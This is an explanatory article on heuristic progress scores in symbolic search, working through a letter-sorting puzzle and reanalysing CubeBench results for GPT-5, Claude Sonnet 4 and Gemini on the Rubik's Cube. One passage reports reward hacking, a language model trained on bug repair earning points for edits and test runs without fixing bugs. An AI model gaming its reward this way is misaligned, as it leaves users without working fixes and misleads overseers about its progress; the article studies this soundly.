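# Heuristic Rewards in Symbolic Search: When They Guide a Capable Agent and When They Mislead It

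## What is a heuristic reward, and how can it mislead a search?

A heuristic reward is a number that an agent receives after each move of a search, hinting whether the move brought it nearer to its goal. The agent is whatever chooses the moves, such as a person, a conventional search program, or a language model that writes and runs code. A heuristic method is one that helps often enough to be worth having. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey written in 1960, Minsky applied the word "heuristic" to any trick that makes problem-solving more efficient, and added that a heuristic program "may often be excused if it fails on some" problems.

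Such hints matter a good deal in symbolic search, the search for a sequence of exact, rule-governed steps from a starting state to a goal state, where symbols describe the states. Theorem proving and solving a Rubik's Cube are both examples. In *CubeBench*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave hints of this kind to language-model agents working on the cube. The hints helped some agents but seemed to hurt the strongest. A puzzle small enough to check by hand shows most clearly how one number can do both.

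### A puzzle with 24 states

The goal of a simple puzzle is to put a row of four letters in alphabetical order, ABCD, by swapping two neighbouring letters at a time. Each arrangement is a *state*, so the puzzle has 24 states. Each state allows three moves (swapping the first, middle or last pair), and this number is the *branching factor*. The starting state, CBAD, is three swaps from the solution, by way of BCAD and BACD.

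In automated planning, a *plan* is a sequence of moves that reaches the goal. *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (Gestrin and Seipp, 2026) uses a definition in which a goal need not specify the whole state. The goal here could also be "A comes first", which six of the 24 rows satisfy.

Anyone who knows the alphabet can sort four letters without searching, but an agent that knows only which swaps the rules permit and how to recognise the solved row has to search blind. One way is breadth-first search, which tries every swap, then every sequence of two, then every sequence of three, until it reaches the solved row. There are 3 sequences of one swap, 9 of two and 27 of three. The worst row, DCBA, needs six swaps, and there are 729 sequences of that length. In general, with branching factor b, there are b^d sequences of d moves, so every extra move in the solution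 multiplies the work.

An agent that remembers the rows it has visited does far less work, since there are only 24 of them. But memory is not enough for longer rows, because a row of twenty letters has about 2.4 × 10^18 arrangements. Minsky gave figures of about 10^40 move choices for checkers and 10^120 for chess, and concluded that faster hardware alone would never be enough. The agent has to use whatever it knows about the problem to decide what to try first.

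### Climbing by a score

One thing it might use is a *progress score*, a number φ(s) that someone assigns to every state s in the hope that higher means nearer to the goal. For the letter puzzle, let φ be the number of letters in their correct places. CBAD scores 2, because B and D are already right. ABCD scores 4, and no other row does. (Planners usually count the other way, with a heuristic that estimates the remaining distance, so that low is good. Nothing important depends on this.)

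The simplest way to use a score is *hill climbing*, which checks every state one move away, steps to the one that raises the score most, and stops when no step raises it. This works well from BADC, where the score is 0. One swap raises it to 2, and a second solves the puzzle.

The climber stops immediately at CBAD because all three swaps lower the score from 2 to 1. CBAD is a *local optimum*, a state that is not the goal but scores higher than everything near it. The climber also stops at CDAB, which scores 0, as do all three of its neighbours. CDAB is part of a *plateau*, a region where no nearby step changes the score. Altogether, a hill climber stops before its first step on four of the 23 unsolved rows. The score can also rank states in the wrong order. BADC is two swaps from the solution but scores 0, lower than DBCA, which scores 2 and is five swaps away.

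An agent can get past some of this with *lookahead*, which means examining states several moves away before choosing a move. At CDAB, two moves of lookahead are enough to find ACDB, which scores 1. At CBAD, the agent needs three, because the solution is the only row that scores above 2.

*Best-first search* keeps a list of every state it has found but not yet explored, and always explores the one with the best score next. It continues even when the best remaining state scores lower than the last one. Starting from CBAD, it wastes at most one step on CBDA, which lies in the wrong direction, before it turns to a row that leads to the solution. *Beam search* keeps only a fixed number of the best states at each depth and discards the rest. A beam two states wide solves CBAD in three moves however it breaks ties, provided it does not return to rows it has already seen. A beam one state wide may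 keep CBDA and continue in the wrong direction.

These methods change how the agent uses the score, but not the score itself, so they can't guide it across a wide plateau, where neighboring states all have the same score. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011), which describes a widely used planner built on best-first search, notes that with a constant heuristic its search behaves like breadth-first search. On a plateau, then, the agent is again searching without guidance until it reaches a state with a different score.

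### Paying for the change in the score

A heuristic reward reports how the score moved. If the agent goes from state s_t to state s_{t+1}, its reward is

R_t = φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t)

This is the form that Gao and colleagues used. It is a *dense reward*, because every move gets one. A *sparse reward* arrives only when the agent reaches the goal. On the shortest route from CBAD the dense rewards come out like this:

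| Move | New row | φ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | CBAD | 2 | |
| 1 | BCAD | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | BACD | 2 | +1 |
| 3 | ABCD | 4 | +2 |

The rewards add up to 2, which is the final score of 4 minus the initial score of 2. That is no accident of this route. Written out, the sum is

[φ(s_1) − φ(s_0)] + [φ(s_2) − φ(s_1)] + [φ(s_3) − φ(s_2)] = φ(s_3) − φ(s_0)

Each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. This happens on a path of any length, and the sum is called a telescoping sum. The total therefore depends only on where the path begins and ends. If the path ends where it began, the total is zero. For example, swapping from CBAD to BCAD and back gives rewards of −1 and then +1. Wiewiora (2003) likens the score to a topography laid over the states. In this analogy, a path that returns to its starting state has no net change in height.

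Other ways of rewarding progress lack this property. Suppose the reward counted rises and ignored falls. An agent could then move back and forth between BCAD and BACD, earning a point on every second move. It would have 4 points after eight moves and could continue indefinitely, whereas solving the puzzle by the route above earns only 3 points in total. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a soccer-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

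Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured the effect with agents learning to cross a small grid. On a grid with one wall, agents that received a reward based on the change in distance to the goal ended with an average success rate of 97 per cent. When the experimenters kept the same distance measure but paid only for gains, not one of ten runs learned the task, and the agents went round in loops. (Their difference reward slightly discounts later scores, as is usual in reinforcement learning, so a loop earned almost nothing instead of exactly nothing.)

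Rewarding the level of the score at every step causes a different problem. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a three-state world in which the agent must pass through a stepping stone that carries a penalty to reach a valuable goal, then wait a long time before it can try again. If the designer rewards the agent with even a twentieth of the goal's value for each time step on the stepping stone, and the wait is long enough, the agent maximises its reward by staying there for ever, which is the worst possible behaviour under the true reward. A difference reward would give zero for staying put.

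Ng, Harada and Russell proved a stronger result in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999): adding the discounted difference form to a task's own reward leaves the best course of action unchanged. But neither that theorem nor the telescoping sum guarantees that φ is a good score.

### Two different failures

A progress score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the goal, and it can fail in two ways that call for opposite remedies.

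A proxy can reach its highest value at a state other than the goal. Suppose a designer reasons that solving the letter puzzle requires moving letters, and so awards a point for every letter that is not in its starting place. CBAD begins at 0. Swapping the first pair gives BCAD, with 2 points, and swapping the last pair gives BCDA, with 4, the maximum. The score rises with each swap, but BCDA is three swaps from the solution, just as CBAD was. The solved row, ABCD, would earn only 2 points, because B and D started in the right places. The difference form does not fix this, since its rewards add up to 4 on the way to BCDA and 2 on the way to ABCD.

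*What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of lessons from training language models, reports the same mistake in software repair. Rewarding only a successful fix gave the model nothing to learn from, because whole groups of attempts failed and so earned the same reward. Adding points for editing a file, running the tests or producing a diff (a record of changed lines) made the rewards differ between attempts, so training could continue. But the model learned to collect these points without fixing the bugs, which is a form of reward hacking.

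In other cases the highest score does mark the goal, but the agent has to accept lower scores to reach it. The count of correct letters is one example. Only ABCD scores 4, so an agent that maximised the count would solve the puzzle. But every shortest solution from DBCA lowers the score from 2 to 1 and then to 0 before raising it again, and an agent that never accepts a lower score cannot reach ABCD.

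The standard illustration is a maze with dead ends, scored by straight-line distance to the exit. The distance is zero only at the exit, but the path there first leads away from it. Lehman and Stanley introduced this maze, and *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) quotes their definition of a deceptive objective as one that misleads a search "by actively pointing the wrong way". Basing the reward on the change in distance at each step doesn't help either, because a robot stuck in a dead end close to the exit keeps nearly all the reward it could have earned.

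How much harm this does depends on the task. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tested a grid with a strip of lava, broken by a single gap, between the agent and the goal. Agents that saw a seven-by-seven patch of the grid ended with an average success rate of 61 per cent when their rewards followed straight-line distance, and 93 per cent when the rewards followed the shortest path through the gap. Agents with no extra reward averaged 76 per cent, so the straight-line reward failed to help, but results varied too much between runs to suggest that it did harm. On the grid with a wall in place of the lava, where agents found the gap easily anyway, all three versions succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time.

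A plateau, where small changes leave the score the same, can be as serious a problem as a false peak. *When Gravity Fails* maps the landscape of logical satisfiability problems, in which a searcher sets variables to true or false until every clause holds. The natural score is the number of violated clauses, which reaches zero exactly when the problem is solved. Even with this score, the local optima were flat regions surrounded by worse states, and in problems with 100 variables the largest often contained more than 10,000 states. Plateaus with an exit to a better state tended to be much larger. Minsky had already suspected that the trouble caused by false peaks was overstated. He thought that on really hard problems, most small changes don't affect the score, and the searcher's first difficulty is finding any significant peak at all.

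A designer can tell the two failures apart by asking where an agent would end up if it had unlimited time to maximise the score. An agent maximising the count of correct letters would end at ABCD, so more search is a remedy, though it takes a lot of computation. If the score is the count of displaced letters, more search only makes the agent more certain to end in the wrong place, so the designer has to change the proxy.

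### A reward that trains and a reward that informs

A reward is a number that can be used in two quite different ways. In reinforcement learning, it is a training signal. Minsky describes a trainer who watches a machine's choices and sends back a positive or negative signal, which makes the machine more or less likely to choose the same way again. This can work even if the trainer doesn't know how to solve the problem and the machine doesn't understand the signal.

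A reward can also be information. Gao and colleagues returned the number to already trained language models as the output of the command that turned a face of the cube. This did not change the models' internal settings. The agent could read the number, write a program that searched for higher ones, or ignore it. In the same study, the reward served as a training signal for a small neural network that learned the cube by policy gradient, a method that makes moves more likely when they have led to reward.

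The first swap out of CBAD earns −1, although it begins a correct solution. In training, that −1 discourages a learner from making the swap until it has succeeded often enough to discover that the later +1 and +2 outweigh the penalty. An agent that only reads the reward can do better immediately if it recognises that a correct solution may have to disturb letters already in place. It can also do worse if it treats each −1 as a mistake and undoes the move. If the agent can see the whole row and knows how the score works, it could have calculated the −1 itself, so the reward adds no information about the puzzle.

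## What happened when AI agents were given progress scores on a Rubik's Cube?

Gao and colleagues built CubeBench mainly to learn how well language models reason about objects in space, and only one of its three experiments concerned progress scores. That experiment is useful because it changed only the number agents received after each move, while the puzzle, the agents and the cubes stayed the same. The paper dates from December 2025, and its title was changed for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, with "Physical Intelligence" replacing "Spatial Reasoning".

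### The cube and the agents

A Rubik's Cube has six faces with nine stickers each, and turning the faces can produce about 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements. In the simplest version of the test, the agent sees the cube as a string of 54 letters, one for the colour of each sticker, face by face. The string for a solved cube has nine Rs for the red front, then nine Gs for the green back, and so on. The agent can turn any face a quarter turn in either direction, which gives it twelve moves.

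Each agent is a language model that works in steps. In each step, it writes its reasoning and Python code, then reads what the code printed. The code can call a command that turns a face and another that returns the current string. A run ends after 20 steps or 30 minutes, but one step can contain a loop that turns the cube thousands of times. With no reward, OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged about 86,000 turns per cube on the easier cubes. However, in several of the published transcripts, the Python interpreter stopped a search that had run too many operations.

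The *depth* of a cube is the smallest number of moves that can solve it. Gao and colleagues measured depth with a solver that finds shortest solutions, then tested five cubes at each of eight depths. The short tasks have depths of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the long tasks have depths of 8, 12, 16 and 20, which is the most moves any cube needs. The solver counts a half turn as one move, but an agent has to make it as two quarter turns, so a cube of depth 4 can take up to eight quarter turns.

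According to the documentation for their code, Gao and colleagues sorted random scrambles by depth, removed some symmetrical cases, and kept the first five at each depth. Cubes of depth 20 are so rare that they took these from an existing list. This left only 20 short cubes and 20 long ones. In the main experiments, an agent attempted each cube once per condition, so a pass rate of 0.05 means one solved cube.

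### Three ways to score a cube

The *sticker score* counts the stickers on the correct face. A solved cube scores 54. A quarter turn from solved puts 12 stickers on the wrong face, which lowers the score to 42. The minimum score is 6, not 9 as Gao and colleagues report. The six centre stickers are always correct, but all the others are wrong if every edge piece is flipped in place and every corner piece is suitably twisted in place.

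The *face score* counts finished faces, from 0 to 6. It is much coarser, because a face with eight correct stickers counts the same as a face with one. The score is 2 when the cube is a quarter turn from solved, since only the turned face and the one opposite are still finished.

The *staged score*, which Gao and colleagues call the heuristic metric, follows a beginner's method of solving the cube in seven stages. The beginner makes a cross on the bottom face, places the bottom corners, fills in the edges of the middle layer and makes a cross on the top face. The beginner then puts the top edges in the right order, moves the top corners into their places and twists those corners the right way round. The score is the number of the highest stage completed, from 0 to 7.

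All three scores reach their maximum only when the cube is solved, so they could mislead an agent only on the way to the solution. The count of correct letters in the four-letter puzzle also reaches its maximum only at the solution.

In the "no reward" condition, the command that turned a face always returned 0 instead of the change in the score. Gao and colleagues do not print the agents' instructions, so it is unclear exactly what the agents knew about this number. The transcripts suggest that they knew roughly what it measured. GPT-5, working with the staged score, set out to "climb from 0 -> 7", that score's exact range. Claude Sonnet 4, working with the sticker score, counted the correct stickers for itself.

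How the score is described to the agent could matter a good deal. An agent told "this is your reward" has more reason to maximise the number than one told "this is a rough hint". Gao and colleagues did not compare different descriptions, so any harm in the results could come partly from their wording.

### Results on the short tasks

Gao and colleagues tested the scores on three models, all from 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro generally available in June, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. These are the shares of the 20 short cubes that each model solved when it could read the full string:

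| Model | No reward | Face score | Sticker score | Staged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

GPT-5 solved 15 cubes with no reward but only 10 with the staged score, which encodes more knowledge of cube-solving than the other two scores. Claude solved one cube with no reward and five with the sticker score. Gao and colleagues suggest that a capable agent has its own strategies, which an outside reward can conflict with, while a weaker agent may have no strong strategy and so benefits from almost any guidance. They support the first claim with a transcript from GPT-5 and the second with one from Claude.

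The idea is plausible, but the table doesn't fit it well. Gemini was about as weak as Claude without a reward, and no score helped it. The face score raised GPT-5's total from 15 to 17, so outside guidance doesn't always conflict with a strong agent's strategies, if it ever does. Also, without a reward, Claude solved only one of 20 cubes and GPT-5 solved 15, so even if the scores had changed results at random, Claude's total would have been more likely to rise and GPT-5's to fall.

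Another difficulty is that agents in the no-reward condition could still compute a sticker score from the string whenever they liked. In one transcript from that condition, GPT-5 worked out how each turn rearranges the letters, simulated the cube in its own program, and ran a beam search that kept the 1,500 states with the fewest wrong stickers at each depth. Such a run uses nearly the same information as a run with the sticker reward, so comparing the two means comparing a score the agent chose to compute with one it was given after every turn.

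(That transcript also contains an error. Gao and colleagues label the cube as depth 8, but GPT-5 solved it in four turns, so its depth cannot be more than four. If the label were right, the run would contradict their finding that no agent solved any cube of depth 8.)

### What 20 cubes can show

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the score made no difference. That probability is about 0.19 for GPT-5's fall from 15 cubes to 10 and about 0.18 for Claude's rise from one to five. Researchers usually want a probability below 0.05 before they treat a difference as more than luck. These two gaps are also the most striking of nine comparisons in the table, which makes luck an even more plausible explanation.

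The test treats the two sets of runs as unrelated, although the agents were given the same 20 cubes each time. Matching the results cube by cube would be more sensitive, but the paper reports only totals. In the strongest possible case for an effect, GPT-5 would have failed five cubes with the staged score that it solved without it, and solved no new ones. If the score made no difference, the chance of all five changes going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)^5, or about 0.06. For Claude, the same calculation with four changes gives 0.125. So neither result would pass the usual 0.05 threshold, even with matched results.

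The staged score may still have been harmful. The data are quite compatible with a real fall from 75 to 50 per cent, which would be a large effect, but also with no effect. An experimenter would need nearly 60 cubes in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of that size. Gao and colleagues could probably have afforded this, since a complete set of 160 GPT-5 runs, covering every cube and every way of showing it, cost them about $153.

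In a separate analysis by depth, the best models had three attempts at each cube, without progress scores. GPT-5's success declined gradually from depth 1 to depth 4 and was zero at depth 8. Three attempts per cube with the staged score would have been much more informative about the fall from 15 to 10.

### When the agent sees only pictures

The strongest evidence that a score can help comes from the versions of the test that replaced the string with an image. One showed the whole cube unfolded flat. Another showed a single face at a time, and a third showed three faces from a corner. In the last two, the agent could change its viewpoint to see the rest. GPT-5's pass rates on the short cubes were:

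| What GPT-5 saw | No reward | Face score | Sticker score | Staged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter string | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Unfolded picture | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| One face at a time | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| View from a corner | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Every score helped with every kind of picture. With the corner view, GPT-5 solved one cube without a score and ten with the sticker score (Fisher's test, p ≈ 0.003). The staged score had seemed to hurt when GPT-5 could read the string, but across the three kinds of picture it raised the number of solved runs from 13 of 60 to 28 of 60. The p-value for that increase is about 0.007 if the runs are treated as independent, which they are not quite, because the same 20 cubes appear in each version. Even so, this is far better evidence than the fall from 15 to 10 with the string.

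One explanation is that the score gave GPT-5 information about the cube's state that it could not reliably read for itself. A program that has the string can test whether the cube is solved by comparing 54 letters. A program that has a picture must first turn pixels into colours and work out which face each sticker is on, and the corner view distorts the stickers' shapes. GPT-5's behaviour without a reward fits this explanation, since a long search is of little use to an agent that can't tell when it has succeeded. It averaged about 86,000 turns per short cube with the string, but 387 with the unfolded picture and 162 with single faces.

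A progress score removes this obstacle. The rewards along a path add up to the change in the score, and the score is highest only on the solved cube. A program can therefore try every short sequence of turns, add up the rewards, and keep the sequence with the largest total. If the search goes deep enough, that sequence solves the cube, and the program never needs a picture. In one recorded run with the corner view, GPT-5 searched using the staged score alone and requested an image only at the end. So when the cube was shown as pictures, part of the score's benefit may have come from helping the agent recognise the goal rather than from steering it there.

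GPT-5 also had more room to improve on pictures because it started so low, but the other two models started low too and improved little, if at all. Claude solved none of its 60 short picture runs without a reward and at most four of 60 with any one score. Gemini solved two without a reward and never more than two with any score. GPT-5, the strongest model, gained the most on pictures, which is the opposite of what we would expect if guidance mainly helped weak agents. A score seems to help most when an agent cannot read the state but can write a program that uses the number well.

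### Searching by program

GPT-5's lead with the string also depended on code. In a further test, Gao and colleagues required the agents to submit pre-planned lists of moves, without loops or other program logic. GPT-5's pass rate on the short cubes fell from 0.75 (15 of 20 cubes) to 0.25 (five of 20). Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.004, so this is one of the few differences in the study that 20 cubes are enough to establish. GPT-5 also went from making about 27,000 times as many turns as the shortest solution to making 73 times as many.

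Other models that had relied on huge searches also did worse. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b fell from 0.20 to zero, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 from 0.15 to zero. Grok-4, which had made fewer than four turns per cube on average even when it could write code, went from 0.20 to 0.30, a difference of two cubes. These agents had no progress scores in either condition, so this comparison doesn't show whether a score could make up for the missing code, or whether it helps only when a program can collect thousands of rewards.

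GPT-5 was "strong" here mostly because it could write and run a search, which is far from knowing how to solve a cube. For comparison, Gao and colleagues trained a small neural network, with five layers of 256 units, on scrambles of one to four turns. It matched GPT-5's 0.75 on the short cubes with an average of about five turns per cube, compared with 86,000 for GPT-5.

Search by program works at depth 4 because there are few sequences to try. A cube has 18 possible moves if half turns count as single moves, so there are 18^4, or about 105,000, sequences of four moves, compared with about 11 billion sequences of eight. None of the three models solved a long cube under any of the four reward conditions, whether they saw the cube as a string or a picture. GPT-5 alone averaged about 438,000 turns on the long cubes and failed all 320 of its attempts.

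A good progress score should have helped most on the long tasks, where blind search could not succeed. The zero pass rates on those tasks are therefore evidence that none of these scores could guide these agents through eight or more moves. They can't show whether one score was better than another, or whether any of them did harm, because a pass rate can't fall below zero.

The agents failed because they lacked a method of finding the moves, not because they misread the string or could not carry out a solution. When Gao and colleagues supplied a ready-made solver that accepted the string as it was, all three models solved every cube, including those of depth 20. A program can also solve a cube of depth 8 with far fewer than 11 billion attempts by searching forwards from the scrambled cube and backwards from the solved one until both searches reach the same state. This takes at most about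 105,000 sequences from each end. GPT-5 tried this technique on a cube of depth 12, but the interpreter stopped the program before it found a solution.

### Solvers written in 2026

By June 2026, models could write programs that solved fully scrambled cubes. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which each model had one attempt to write a solver in Python. The program could use only Python's standard library, so the model had to write both the cube simulation and the search method. Sakana AI then ran each program on 300 scrambled cubes that the models had not seen and checked the answers with separate software.

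The test covered GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, along with two systems from Sakana AI. Fugu passes each request to one of several models, and Fugu-Ultra can divide a problem among them. Both systems and one of the three single models wrote programs that solved all 300 cubes. The other two models' programs crashed before solving any. Sakana AI does not identify which of the three models succeeded. Fugu-Ultra's solver averaged 19.72 moves and took about 73 seconds per cube, while Fugu's averaged 21.15 moves and took less than two seconds.

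The change is large, since every model failed on every cube of depth 8 in the results Gao and colleagues had published six months earlier. But the two tests measure different things. A CubeBench agent has to solve a given cube within 20 steps, using an interpreter that cuts off long computations. Sakana AI's models wrote a program once, without feedback and without handling a cube themselves, and the program could then use over a minute of computing time on each cube. A model can do well on Sakana AI's test by remembering how published cube solvers work, which is a real skill but a different one from working out how to solve an unfamiliar puzzle.

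The results on the 300 cubes are also weaker evidence about the models than they seem, because they test only one program from each model, and a single bug can make a program fail on every cube. A second attempt might have reversed some of the results.

Sakana AI's result shows that language models can solve cubes of depth 8 or more. But none of the models were given a progress score, so it remains unclear whether the staged score would still make a 2026 model fail any of the short cubes that GPT-5 seemed to lose because of it.

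## Why did one score lead to the solution while another stalled?

Gao and colleagues published three transcripts from the reward experiment. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 follows the sticker score to what is almost certainly a solved cube. In the other two, GPT-5 follows the staged score, succeeding in three turns in one and getting nowhere in more than 1,200 in the other. The transcripts were included to illustrate the paper's argument, so we can't tell from them how often a score helps or hurts. But the cubes start only two or three moves from solved, so we can work out by hand what each score was worth at every turn.

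The letters F, B, L, R, U and D stand for the front, back, left, right, top ("up") and bottom ("down") faces. A letter alone means a clockwise quarter turn of that face, and a letter with an apostrophe means an anticlockwise one.

### Claude climbs the sticker score

Claude's cube had a depth of 2, and Claude could read the full string. It used a very simple form of hill climbing, in which it turned a face, kept the turn if the reward was positive, and reversed it if not. Claude gained 10 points from L and kept it, lost 12 from U and reversed it, and then gained 12 from D.

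A quarter turn moves only 12 stickers from one face to another, three from each of the four faces around the one that turns, so no single turn can change the sticker score by more than 12. On a cube one quarter turn from solved, those 12 stickers are wrong and the score is 42, so the right turn raises it by the maximum of 12. The penalty for U is consistent with this. Only the bottom layer was out of line, so the 12 side stickers of the top layer were all correct, and turning that layer misplaced them all. The score must have gone from 32 to 42 to 54. The transcript ends before Claude confirms that the cube is solved, but it almost certainly was.

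Claude was also a little lucky. In the printed step, its program tried only clockwise turns. If the cube had needed D' instead of D, D would have left the same 12 stickers wrong, the reward would have been 0, and the program would have reversed the turn and moved to another face.

The same thing happens on a cube that is one half turn from solved, which the study counts as depth 1. An agent needs two quarter turns to solve it, and the first doesn't raise the score. A climber that only makes turns that raise the score would stop without solving it, even though it is the easiest kind of cube in the test.

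### What the scores are worth one turn from the goal

Twelve different cubes are a single quarter turn from solved, one for each face and direction. A useful score should make them look much better than a scrambled cube. This is how the three scores rate them, if the staged score follows the paper's written definition and the white face is always the bottom:

| Cube | Sticker score | Face score | Staged score |
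|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 54 | 6 | 7 |
| Top face turned (2 cubes) | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| Any other face turned (10 cubes) | 42 | 2 | 0 |
| Thoroughly scrambled | 14 on average | almost always 0 | almost always 0 |

The sticker score clearly separates these cubes from a scrambled one, and the face score does so more crudely. The staged score gives ten of the twelve a 0, the same as a scrambled cube. Its first stage is a cross on the bottom face, which needs four edge pieces in the right places, with their side colours matching the faces around them. Turning any side face moves one of the four out of place, and turning the bottom face moves all of them. If the first stage fails, the other six add nothing to the score, however much of the cube is in order. Only turning the top face keeps the lower stages complete. The two cubes made this way score 4, because their top edges form a cross but are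 not yet in their correct positions.

The stages of a beginner's method are meant to show how much of the method someone has completed, not how close the cube is to being solved. A person who follows the method will often scramble a nearly solved cube while making the first cross.

The score is also zero for almost every state of the cube. The four edges that form the cross can occupy 12 × 11 × 10 × 9 combinations of places, and each can face either of two ways, which makes 190,080 arrangements. Only one of these is the finished cross, so a random cube has about a 1 in 190,000 chance of a nonzero score.

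### GPT-5 climbs the staged score without looking

However, GPT-5's successful climb doesn't fit this definition. It happened in the corner-view run on a cube of depth 3, where GPT-5 requested an image only at the end. In each round, its program tried all 12 single turns and applied the best one if it raised the score. If none did, it tried every pair of turns, and if no pair helped, every sequence of three. The program applied D and B' together, which raised the score by 4, then D', which raised it by 2, and then found nothing better.

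If those turns solved the cube, as the depth of 3 suggests, the score ended at 7, so it must have started at 1 and been 5 before the last turn. But the last turn was D', which turns the bottom face. With white fixed as the bottom, a cube with only its bottom layer misaligned scores 0, not 5.

Choosing a different fixed face as the bottom doesn't help. In the starting position, found by working backwards from the solved cube, only the front face has a finished cross. A score that always treated the front as the bottom would start at 1, but it would be 0 before the last turn, because turning the bottom layer breaks the front cross. A score that always used the top face would start at 0.

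The most likely explanation is that the project's code scores the cube six times, once with each face as the bottom, and keeps the best result. It would also have to count the last layer's edges as ordered when they are in the right order around the face, even if the whole layer still needs a turn, because the written definition gives 4 here and the log implies 5. This is an inference from the logged rewards, but it also fits the transcript of the failed climb. This "best-face" score is better than the written one because it gives a 5 to all twelve cubes that are one quarter turn from solved.

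On this reading, the score went from 1 to 0 to 5 to 7. The first correct turn lost a point, so a hill climber that looked only one turn ahead would have stopped immediately. According to the log, the program went on to try pairs of turns, which confirms that no single turn raised the score. Looking two turns ahead was enough, because the second turn raised the score to 5.

The staged score only let the program skip the sequences of three quarter-turns, its last and largest batch. The program would have tried all of them if necessary, so a score of 0 everywhere except on the solved cube would also have led it to the solution in its first round.

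### The same score stalls

In the third transcript, GPT-5 had more information because it could read the full string. The cube again had a depth of 3, and the reward again came from the staged score. GPT-5 first planned to climb the reward greedily because, it wrote, "we can get a heuristic reward for each move".

The program differed from the one in the successful run in only two ways. It looked two turns ahead instead of three, and when it found no gain, it made a few random turns, which GPT-5 called a "shake", to escape a local optimum. It ran for 600 rounds and kept 1,210 turns. It printed its total gain every 20 rounds, and the total was 0 in 29 of the 30 printouts and 1 in the other.

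The starting string shows how close the cube was. The three turns F', D' and F' solve it. These are the scores along that route:

| Position | Sticker | Face | Staged (white bottom) | Staged (best face) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After F' | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After D' | 42 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| After F' (solved) | 54 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

With white fixed as the bottom, the program fails because the score is 0 until the cube is solved, and the program looks only two turns ahead when the solution is three turns away.

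Under the best-face version, which fits the logs better, F' followed by D' would have gained 5 points, and a two-turn lookahead could have found that pair. But the program checked pairs only when no single turn raised the score, and at the start D' alone would have raised it by 1 point by completing a cross on the back face. The program would therefore have chosen D' without checking any pairs.

That turn moved the cube from three quarter turns from solved to four. From there, no single turn or pair of turns raises the score again. The shortest sequence that does takes three turns, reversing D' and then making the F' and D' that the program had missed, for a net gain of 4. The program that succeeded on the other cube looked three turns ahead, so it could have found this sequence. Its own cube also had no single first turn that raised the score. GPT-5 therefore got opposite results from the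 same score because the program that stalled looked slightly less far ahead and happened to gain a point from a wrong turn.

### What the random shakes did

The shake was probably the most damaging part of the program on this cube, though it can be a sensible way off a small local optimum. By round 20 the program had made 33 turns on a cube that needed three. It kept about two turns per round on average, which suggests that nearly every round ended in a shake.

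GPT-5 started with one of the easiest cubes in the test, which had 30 stickers on the correct face. After all its score-guided attempts had failed, it printed a string showing a cube with only 14. Its moves had made the cube an ordinary hard one, since a thoroughly scrambled cube also has 14 on average. The six centres never move, and one in six of the other 48 stickers is on the correct face by chance.

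There the staged score gives almost no guidance. Even counting a cross on any of the six faces, only about one position in 32,000 scores above 0. One or two quarter turns from a typical position can reach 126 others, so about one round in 250 would find a gain. Over 600 rounds that is two or three small gains, each of which the next shake would probably destroy. The log shows a single score of 1, which is about what one would expect.

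GPT-5 then tried other ways to use the score, but none solved the cube. Gao and colleagues describe them as a depth-first search guided by the reward, a random search over short sequences, and a search built from standard cube algorithms.

GPT-5's depth-first search accepted only turns with a reward of zero or more, to avoid losing progress. From the original cube, this rule would have allowed the solution F', D', F' under either version of the score, because none of its turns loses a point. But the test environment did not reset the cube between steps, so the search started from the position the shakes had left, branched too widely and hit the interpreter's limit on operations.

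The standard algorithms were even less likely to earn a reward. Sune, for example, is a fixed sequence that cubers use to turn the corners of the last layer once everything below is solved. GPT-5 ran each sequence from its small library, added up the rewards, and kept the result only if the total was positive. On a scrambled cube with a score of 0, such a sequence can earn a point only by completing a cross by accident.

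GPT-5's first program kept a list of the turns it had made, so GPT-5 could have returned to the starting position by reversing them in order. None of the plans printed for its other score-guided attempts mentions doing this. In those plans, GPT-5 attributes the lack of progress to the search method and each time proposes a new way to raise the same score.

### Counting instead of climbing

A plain search without any score would have been quicker. The beam search that GPT-5 wrote in the no-reward condition printed the number of new positions at each distance from the starting cube: 12 after one quarter turn, 114 after two and 1,068 after three. The counts are the same from the solved cube, so only 1,068 positions are exactly three quarter turns from solved.

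The study counts half turns as single moves, so its depth-3 group is somewhat larger, at 3,240 positions. This cube belongs to both groups because its shortest solution contains no half turns.

There are 12 + 144 + 1,728 = 1,884 sequences of up to three quarter turns. A program that makes each turn on the real cube and then reverses it needs 3,768 turns to check them all, and it can stop as soon as the string shows a solved cube. Covering every depth-3 cube in the study also requires half turns, which raises the total to about 16,500 quarter turns.

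GPT-5's climbing program used far more turns. In a round with no gain from a single turn, it made and reversed 12 single turns and then 144 pairs, which takes 336 turns. Over 600 rounds, that is about 200,000 turns, in addition to the 1,210 it kept. The complete search that solves the cube would have taken about as many turns as 11 of those rounds.

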